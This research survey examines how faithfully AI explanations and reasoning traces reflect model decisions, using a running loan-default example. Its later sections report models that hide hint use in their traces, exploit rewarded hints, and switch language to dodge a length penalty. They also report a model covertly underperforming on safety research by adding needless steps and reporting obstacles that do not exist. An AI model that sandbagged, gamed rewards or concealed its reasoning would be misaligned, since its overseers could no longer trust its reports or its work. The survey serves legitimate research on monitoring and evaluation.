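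Other researchers have replaced maximum mutual information as the training goal. Liu and colleagues describe a method that scores the selected text by the size of the network's final internal response to it, instead of by prediction error. Another method, Inter_RAT, adjusts statistically for misleading correlations in the original data. It agreed with human markings less well than Lei and colleagues' design in seven of the nine beer tests, although its training was unstable. Adjusting for correlations in the data is unlikely to remove those that the selector creates. A new way of scoring the extract also does not, by itself, limit what the selector can use to choose it.

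### What the construction guarantees

The construction guarantees that two files with the same extract, passed on in the same form, get the same prediction. The rest of a file may still affect the prediction by influencing which text is selected. Liu and colleagues describe the benefit of Lei and colleagues' design as certainty that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction, but this is true only once the selection is fixed.

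Suppose the lender's model uses the sensible-looking code, and the applicant reduces the card balances from 92% of their limits to 10%. The selector now places the file in the safer group and keeps "Same employer for nine years" instead of "Two missed payments". The estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.05, although the missed payments are still in the file and neither explanation includes the card balances.

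Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the model predict from the full text first, then select supporting words and check that those words alone lead to the same prediction. This removes any reason for the selection to act as a code, because it cannot affect the prediction. But the check shows only that the words are enough to support the answer. "Two missed payments" could pass even if the card balances had determined the prediction. Zheng and colleagues want the rationale to come first, and object that models may respond arbitrarily to fragments unlike their training texts.

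Keeping the explain-first order therefore requires limits on the selector. Holvoet suggests a selector too simple to work out the answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe one that summarises the text without access to the prediction task. A fixed rule would be even stricter. If the lender always passed on only the sentence about missed payments, the choice of sentence could carry no information and the card balances could not affect the estimate. But the predictor would also lose any information in those balances about the risk of default.

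## What do tests that change the input or the explanation show?

Limits on the selector make it harder for the selector to use a hidden code, but the finished model still needs testing. The usual test is to change the input or the explanation, run the model again and compare the predictions.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two standard scores for extracts. ERASER is a benchmark of seven sets of texts in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its chosen answer when it has the whole input x, r for the rationale, and x∖r for the input with the rationale removed. Then

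sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

All three probabilities are for the answer the model chose when given the whole input, even if it would choose a different answer for the shortened text.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of default at 0.80 from the whole loan file, 0.76 from the rationale "Two missed payments" alone, and 0.35 from the file without those words. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04, and comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. In this example, the three words alone nearly reproduce the estimate, and without them the model would no longer predict default.

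Both scores can be misleading about how much a piece of text influenced the estimate. Deleting "Same employer for nine years" might raise the estimate to 0.88, which gives a comprehensiveness of −0.08. DeYoung and colleagues call a negative value counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction, but the sentence did affect the estimate by lowering it. Redundant evidence causes a different problem. If the high card balances were enough for a model to return 0.78, deleting the missed payments would change the estimate by only 0.02, and a lender might wrongly conclude that the model had not used them.

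Longer rationales also tend to score better. A "rationale" consisting of the whole file has a sufficiency of exactly 0, and if the model returns 0.30 for an empty file, its comprehensiveness is 0.50. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods at equal lengths. Each method ranks the words by importance, and the testers remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn. The final score is the average fall in probability, counting a zero for removing nothing:

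average comprehensiveness = (0 + d₁ + d₅ + d₁₀ + d₂₀ + d₅₀) / 6

If the falls for a long loan file were 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.50, the score would be 1.32 / 6 = 0.22. Sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that it keeps the top words instead of removing them.

DeYoung and colleagues used these averages to compare three post-hoc word-ranking methods with a random ranking. All the classifiers in the table used BERT and had access to the full text.

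| Ranking | Film reviews: compr. | Film reviews: suff. | Fact-checking: compr. | Fact-checking: suff. | e-SNLI: compr. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

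LIME did best on every measure in this test, but it had an advantage because its own procedure is similar to the test. On fact-checking, attention did barely better than a random ranking. On film reviews, attention agreed with human markings better than LIME (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence less than removing LIME's. One would expect this pattern from an explanation that is more plausible than faithful.

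DeYoung and colleagues did not calculate these scores for models that select words and then predict, because they regarded such models as faithful by construction. If the predictor gets the same rationale again, it makes the same prediction, so sufficiency is 0. But a predictor that treats the word "last" as a code for high risk also scores 0, so sufficiency can't detect such codes. Comprehensiveness might, if the tester deletes the rationale from the file and runs the selector and predictor again. If the selector then signals high risk in another way and the estimate stays near 0.80, the selector evidently used information from the file that was missing from its first rationale.

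### Unfamiliar inputs

Without its rationale, the loan file reads "last year. Card balances at 92% of their limits. Same employer for nine years." Most classifiers train on complete texts, so a file that begins mid-sentence is unusual input. The fall from 0.80 to 0.35 might reflect the missing evidence or an arbitrary response to the strange text.

Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal (2021) developed this objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability*. They argue that when an input is "out of distribution", or unlike the training data, a model's output depends partly on chance factors, such as the random numbers from which its training started. Two models that behave identically on complete loan files could then get different comprehensiveness scores for the same rationale, and the difference would not reflect how either model assesses real applicants.

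They propose adding texts with missing words to the training data, so that the model is already familiar with fragments when it is tested. This seems right where the lender controls the training, but it produces a different model from the one the lender would otherwise have used. It doesn't help with a model that the lender bought ready-made.

Another test, called ROAR, removes the supposedly important words from all the data and trains a new model on what remains, so the new model is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on. DeYoung and colleagues note that their own averages resemble ROAR, except that they reuse the existing model. However, retraining shows whether other information can replace the removed words, which doesn't establish whether the original model used them. If people who miss payments also tend to have high card balances, a new model could learn to make nearly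 the same estimates from the balances, even if the original model had relied on the missed payments.

An easier check is to compare each score with the score for deleting the same number of words at random, which also produces strange text. On film reviews, random deletions lowered the model's confidence by 0.058 on average, while deleting the words LIME selected lowered it by 0.187. The strangeness of the text alone probably doesn't explain all of the larger drop. The comparison is imperfect because removing a sentence's verbs may damage it more than removing the same number of words at random.

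The tester could also replace words instead of deleting them. "No missed payments last year" would be a normal way to begin a good applicant's file. But the size of the fall depends on the replacement, and "One missed payment last year" might give a much smaller one.

Explain-then-predict models partly avoid the problem. Their predictors are trained on short extracts, so the output for "Two missed payments" is meaningful. The predictor may still respond oddly to the text that remains when the extract is removed, because the selector usually keeps words that carry evidence, and so the predictor is rarely trained on text without them.

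### Does the explanation mention the change?

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, 2023) tests free-text explanations by inserting a word into the input. If the new word changes the model's answer and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation is unfaithful. For example, adding "disputed" to the loan file gives "Two disputed missed payments last year". Suppose the estimate then falls from 0.80 to 0.45, so the answer changes from "default" to "repay", but the new explanation mentions only the nine years with one employer. That explanation is unfaithful because it omits "disputed".

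Atanasova and colleagues also proposed building a new input from only the reasons in an explanation and checking whether the model gives the same answer. This is roughly a sufficiency test for free-text explanations.

The insertion test can catch an unfaithful explanation, but passing it proves little. A model could pass every time by copying out the whole input as its explanation. An earlier paper by Siegel and colleagues (2024) fixed this by also counting the inserted words that made no difference. Siegel and colleagues then simplified that method in their 2025 study. Let D be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it does not. The two scores are

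original score = the share of cases with M = 1, among those with D = 1

new score = the correlation between M and D

Suppose a lender makes 100 insertions and gets these results:

| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 12 | 8 |
| Answer unchanged | 16 | 64 |

The original score is 12 / 20 = 60%. The correlation is

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 0.36

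Suppose the lender asks for longer explanations, and the new ones mention 18 of the 20 words that mattered but also 40 of the 80 that did not. The original score rises to 90%, while the correlation falls slightly to 0.32. The longer explanations include more of the words that mattered, but a reader has less reason to think any particular word in them was important.

Siegel and colleagues ran this test on 62 language models from eight families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into e-SNLI pairs and two sets of commonsense questions, making 20,000 insertions in each. Random insertions usually produce odd sentences, so the researchers had another language model rate how natural each sentence was and kept only the top 5%. They also had every model generate its most likely text, so that its output wouldn't vary randomly between runs.

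Larger models were consistently more faithful by these measures. Models trained to follow instructions scored higher than models that only imitated human explanations on one set of commonsense questions, but lower on e-SNLI. Much of this difference was due to the length of the explanations. The imitating models wrote long or short explanations depending on the human examples in the prompt, and longer explanations mentioned more of the words that mattered but also more of those that didn't. Telling models to be "concise" or "comprehensive" led to the same trade-off. There was little evidence that instruction training improved this trade-off for models of similar size.

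Across all the settings, the simplified correlation accounted for 92% of the variation in the more detailed version, which uses exact probabilities, while Atanasova's original score accounted for only 6%. A lender who compared two models on the original score could easily mistake the wordier one for the more faithful one.

Even the better score depends on matching words. An explanation that calls the payments "contested" instead of "disputed" would count as a failure, while one that repeats "disputed" in passing would count as a success. The test also covers only words the tester added, so it gives no direct evidence about whether an explanation mentions the reasons already in the file, such as the card balances.

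### Early experiments on reasoning traces

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so testers can change the trace as well as the input. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2025 and used models that are long out of date, but later researchers have mostly kept the same experimental designs.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added a bias to the prompt. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example was option (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. On 13 reasoning tasks, these biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%. The models wrote traces that argued for the biased answer, but of 426 such traces the researchers read, only one mentioned the bias. A lender could create a similar bias by accident if its prompt contained ten example files that all ended in a refusal.

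In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the traces instead. They cut a trace short and made the model answer immediately, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same despite such changes, the model probably didn't need the trace. Averaged across the cutting points, cutting the trace short changed the answer 44% of the time on a set of algebra problems but only 2% of the time on easy school science questions.

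For the loan file, the trace might begin "The applicant missed two payments last year." A tester could change this to "The applicant missed no payments last year." If the model still returns 0.80, it may not have used the trace. But it may also have corrected the mistake from the file, which would be sensible and harder to call unfaithful. Truncating the trace avoids this ambiguity because it adds nothing false.

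Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their traces on most of their tasks, while Siegel and colleagues found that larger models were more faithful. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. A larger model may be able to work out the answer without writing anything down, and also be better at naming the words that influenced it. Naming the right influences is probably more useful to an applicant than dependence on the trace. But that dependence also matters to an overseer who reads the trace to catch a bad decision before it happens.

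In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained specifically to reason at length before answering. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

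The researchers also trained models in environments where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. A lender who searched the traces from those five environments for signs of this behavior would have found almost none.

### Tasks that need the trace

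The model can copy a hinted answer without any intermediate steps, so it doesn't have to write about the hint. Some researchers therefore expect traces to be more faithful on tasks that the model can't do without writing out intermediate steps.

The reason is that a transformer processes each small piece of text through a fixed number of layers, from bottom to top. A result that appears in a late layer can't return to an early layer within the same pass. Once the model writes the result down, though, the text becomes part of the input for the next pass, and the early layers can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that a long series of dependent steps has to go through the trace, which acts as working memory. Lanham's results fit this argument, since truncation mattered most on algebra, where each step uses the one before.

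A model probably doesn't need a trace to assess our applicant. The file contains three short facts, which a small formula can combine, as in the earlier example with weights. The model could easily arrive at 0.80 before it writes anything, and then write a trace about the facts loan officers usually cite. The argument from necessity would be more reassuring if the model had to work out from three years of bank statements whether the applicant could afford the repayments each month.

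A hard question does not guarantee a faithful trace either. Yanda Chen's team found that models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of two question sets. A hard question requires a long trace only if the model works out the answer itself, and a hint lets it skip that work while still writing something that looks like a solution.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested a broader range of cases, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Monitorability is a more practical standard than faithfulness. It measures whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint or cheated on a coding task. A monitor could detect cheating even from a trace that describes many details of the reasoning inaccurately.

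The evaluations followed three designs. Some changed the model's situation and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour changed, much as Turpin and Yanda Chen had done. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, such as mathematics questions that need a particular theorem, and tested whether the monitor could tell which steps the model took. The rest tested whether the monitor could predict a known property of the output.

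In almost every setting, reading the traces worked much better than reading only the actions and final answers. Longer traces were easier to monitor. One exception was a task that tested whether a model would agree with the user to please them, where monitorability was very low. This is a concern for lending, because a loan officer who writes "this one looks risky to me" above the file invites that kind of agreement.

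OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully, made monitoring more accurate. Most of the improvement came from the new trace the model wrote while preparing its reply. An applicant who asked the model why it refused them would normally see only the reply.

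Long traces cost money, so developers have an incentive to shorten them, and this might remove the useful parts first. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of shortening traces on three reasoning models: a fixed limit on length, a separate target for each question, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same question. Shortening harmed faithfulness and monitorability in some cases but not all. The paper also cites an experiment in which a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, but the models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which would make the trace useless to a loan officer who can't read it.

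The argument from necessity is also incomplete because a trace might have to carry some information without carrying it in a form that a monitor would recognise, or without revealing why the model chose one approach over another. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures of this kind. It uses several levels of need instead of dividing tasks into those that need a trace and those that do not. It also separates monitoring for influences (why the model gave an answer) from monitoring for process (what steps it took). The distinction is useful because a trace may have to contain the arithmetic for a loan decision, but it does not have to mention that the applicant's postcode had already decided the outcome.

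### Results from 2026

How much protection comes from a model's need to write out its reasoning depends on how much it can do without writing any, and that is changing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. The models ranged from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The researchers used two indirect measures, which were how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can change what its reasoning contains when asked to (controllability).

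Better basic training let models do more without a trace, as did some changes to the network's design. Wang and colleagues measured the quality of the training by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text more accurately. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

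Both measures are imperfect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can edit its trace on request may never do so unprompted. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests the more controllable models were no better at evading a monitor. The results are good evidence that the conditions for an unfaithful trace are becoming more common, but weaker evidence about how often traces are unfaithful.

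They also qualify OpenAI's 2025 finding that two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably harm monitorability. OpenAI warned at the time that much larger runs might. The later study measured something else, so it does not directly contradict that finding, but it does make it less reassuring.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further results in which lower perplexity was associated with more work that left no written trace. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. If so, the model can take more steps before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument from working memory. In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*,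 OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on safety work resembles the results of older experiments with biased prompts, except that OpenAI's researchers first noticed it in ordinary use. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their account. The model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. To test whether the safety topic was responsible, the researchers gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. It met about 16% of a hidden list of requirements when the task was framed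 as capabilities work and about 10% when it was framed as safety research. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

In most of the sessions where the researchers first noticed the problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the automatic monitors did not flag misalignment. Traces sometimes included a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and suggested that the model might treat the tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. Whatever the reason, the framing affected the work, and the trace usually didn't show how.

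The matched design revealed the problem. Someone reading a single session would have seen a model struggling with a hard task. Similarly, a loan officer who reads one trace about missed payments has no reason to doubt it, but running the same file with two different postcodes can show whether the estimate changes and whether either trace mentions the postcode.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

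A self-explanation is an explanation that a language model writes of its own decision. Most tests of faithfulness change the input and compare the predictions. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that this method rests on three assumptions, identified earlier by Jacovi and Goldberg, that fail for language models.

These tests assume that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Language models can also give different answers and explanations to the same prompt between runs, so if a test runs each input only once, a changed answer may be due to chance. Siegel and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most likely text, but a lender's model might not run that way in daily use.

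Repeating the test is a simple way to separate the effect of an edit from random variation. Suppose the lender runs the unchanged loan file 100 times and the model refuses the loan 90 times. If it refuses 88 times out of 100 after someone deletes a comma and 40 times after someone deletes the missed payments, random variation is a poor explanation for the drop to 40.

The comma matters because of another assumption, that a model treats similar inputs similarly if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that small changes in spacing, capital letters or punctuation can alter a language model's answer. If deleting the comma changes the decision, the decision depended on the comma, and an explanation that cites only missed payments is unfaithful to that extent, even though no sensible explanation would mention a comma. This sensitivity is a fault in the model, and it is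 fair to test for it. But testers should measure the effect of trivial edits separately and not count it as evidence about the reasons in the file.

The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently. A language model may rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still call a review positive after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that if the explanation cited those words, the unchanged prediction can count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The test is still useful in that case, but only for detecting unfaithfulness. The prediction might also stay the same because the input contains redundant evidence, like the card balances that could replace the missed payments.

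Their most practical concern is that altered inputs may be unfamiliar to the model, an old problem that takes a new form with language models. A language model may refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural, which is different from giving a lower estimate of risk. If another language model writes the altered inputs, they may also contain patterns that affect the tested model's answers apart from the intended change. Siegel and colleagues used a language model to filter their insertions, so their results carry some of this risk.

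Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that asking for an explanation can change the decision, whereas a faithful explanation requires the two to be separate. This objection is strong when the explanation is supposed to describe a decision already made. It is much weaker for explain-then-predict models, because their explanations are meant to change the prediction. It would be more worrying if the lender could rewrite the trace without changing the 0.80.

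## Does an explanation help others predict what the model will do?

Besides editing inputs and explanations, a tester can give an explanation to an observer and count how often the observer correctly predicts what the model will do. Researchers call this success rate simulatability. An explanation that reflects what the model's decisions depend on should increase simulatability.

Suppose the lender's model returns 0.80 for our applicant and gives the two missed payments as the reason. An observer would expect a high estimate for an applicant who is identical except that their card balances are at 10% of their limits. If the model returns 0.30 for that applicant, the explanation was misleading.

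### Predicting the answer to the same question

In the simplest version of the test, the observer predicts the model's answer on the same input that the explanation is about. But the explanation can give away the answer, a problem called label leakage. For example, "This applicant will probably default" allows a perfect prediction but gives no reason for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that even human explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time on commonsense questions and 97% of the time on e-SNLI.

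Their observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can get the output right from the explanation alone. The score is then

LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

where each gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Here is an invented example with 100 loan files.

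| Explanations | Files | Right from the file alone | Right from the file and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 | 90 | +30 points |
| Not leaking | 10 | 7 | 5 | −20 points |

Over all 100 files, accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, but the adjusted score is only (30 − 20) / 2 = 5 points, because explanations that didn't give away the answer lowered the observer's accuracy by 20 points. The score gives both groups equal weight, so the leaking explanations don't dominate it just because there are more of them. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often points clearly to one answer.

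The observer was a T5 language model. On e-SNLI, the observer predicted 99.97% of the outputs of a model that wrote its explanations to fit its labels, but the adjusted score was 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. A second model, which explained first and then predicted from the input and explanation together, scored 0.6. On commonsense questions, this second model scored 3.8, compared with 14.7 for human explanations. Its explanations tended to leak on examples where the observer could already guess the answer from the input.

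T5 is a rough substitute for a person. When three of the researchers played the observer on 600 examples, their results correlated with T5's at 0.53 on whether an explanation leaked the answer, but only 0.29 on whether it helped. Paid online workers also rated the explanations, and their ratings followed leakage more closely than the adjusted score, so people seem to like explanations that make the answer obvious.

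### Predicting answers to new questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reduced the leakage problem by asking about counterfactuals, which are different but related inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of counterfactuals on which the model gives the answer its explanation implies, counting only those for which the explanation implies an answer.

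In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. On such yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it explained first and 83.9% when it answered first. Chen and colleagues had expected explaining first to do better, but found no clear difference on either of their tasks. Precision also had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations more predictive.

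A precision of 81% is hard to interpret, because an observer might have guessed many of the answers without any explanation. Some counterfactuals also test general knowledge. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will also say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would still need to know what weight it would give the bill.

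### Normalized simulatability gain

Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues addressed both problems in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published at ICML in 2026. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another language model, receives the question, the answer and a similar case, and predicts the model's answer on the similar case.
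3. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so they removed a quarter of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.60 to 0.65 gives a gain of only 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, because the observer started with more errors. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the observer.

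The similar cases are real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues used real records because artificial edits can produce impossible people. One earlier method turned a breast cancer patient in her sixties into one in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40. Real records also allow two features to change together, which tests whether an explanation captures how they interact.

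The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five language models as observers. It used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tabular and were about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh, Moral Machines, concerns whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. Every question had two possible answers.

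### Results for 18 models

Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models. The table shows ten of them, with results averaged over the five observers.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
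| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, but the pattern was less regular elsewhere. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, 36.5%, and the closed models showed no clear trend. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little difference. Gemma 3 4B's predictions were right only 52.6% of the time on average across the six datasets with known outcomes, so a model's explanations can be comparatively good even when its predictions are little better than chance.

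An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Some of those observers may have been wrong without the explanation too. Random variation in a model's answers also causes some errors. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness can't explain most of the errors.

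The gain averaged 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one Moral Machines dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving when the number of deaths is the same. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction, then went against it after the swap. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but the stated principle did not predict the next answer.

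Predicting income is closer to lending. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, citing mainly her job as an executive. It made the opposite prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, education and hours, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both features changed, the example doesn't show which one mattered. Across the income data, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not.

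### Do explanations help more when they come first?

Mayne and colleagues put the answer before the explanation in some prompts and after it in others, and their main results combine both orders. They also compared the Qwen models' reasoning traces with their explanations for users, and the explanations helped observers more. The traces were over five times as long as the explanations, and only the explanations had to name the most important factors.

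Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the opposite. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The models' reasoning traces raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after answering raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that a post-hoc method identified as most influential on the answer raised it by 10 to 17 points.

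Traces may have an unfair advantage in this test. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the trace includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention the office the new question is about, which nearly reveals the model's answer. A trace about one loan applicant would rarely contain the answer for another. The better results for traces therefore don't show that explaining first would make a lender's model easier to predict.

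### Do models know something about themselves?

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behavior, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another family's explanation | Difference |
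|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, and Claude's emphasized her low pay for her age and education. For a similar employee with longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five observers predicted each model's answer for the second employee correctly when they saw that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

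Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider can't get from their inputs and outputs. The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small. Explanations from other model families provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had no information about the original model beyond its answer. Hong and Roth found a similar pattern with reasoning traces. Llama 3's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

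Most later studies of self-knowledge have been less favourable, though they used different tests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour no better than the second did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' statements about themselves describe other models about as well as they describe the models that made them. In *The Quine Test* (2026), self-descriptions and outsiders' descriptions predicted a model's choices about equally well when both were based on records of its earlier choices (0.852 and 0.846). Self-descriptions based on introspection scored higher, at 0.904, but the models wrote them from different information and a different prompt.

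Other evidence supports self-knowledge. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more closely than the old records it had trained on. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the overall evidence mixed. Even a real advantage in self-prediction might not involve insight into reasoning, because a model can predict its own behaviour by working out what it would answer and using the result, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out. A lender's model could predict its output for an applicant with lower card balances this way without having any record of why it returned 0.80.

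### Can an explanation predict well without giving the cause?

If missed payments and high card balances usually go together, explanations that cite missed payments could help an observer predict most of the lender's decisions even if the model used only the balances. Comparing very similar applicants helps detect this, because some pairs will differ in their balances but not in their missed payments. But the method uses only existing records, and such pairs are rare when the features are closely linked. Artificially editing a record could separate the features, but might create an unrealistic applicant.

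Explanations may also help by making observers more cautious about predicting that a model will change its answer. In Mayne and colleagues' study, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20%. The researchers regard this as correcting a bias in the observers, which makes accuracy with explanations a better guide to faithfulness. But an explanation that only made the original answer sound firm could have the same effect. The comparison with explanations from other model families partly controls for this, and it leaves an advantage of only 2 to 4 points.

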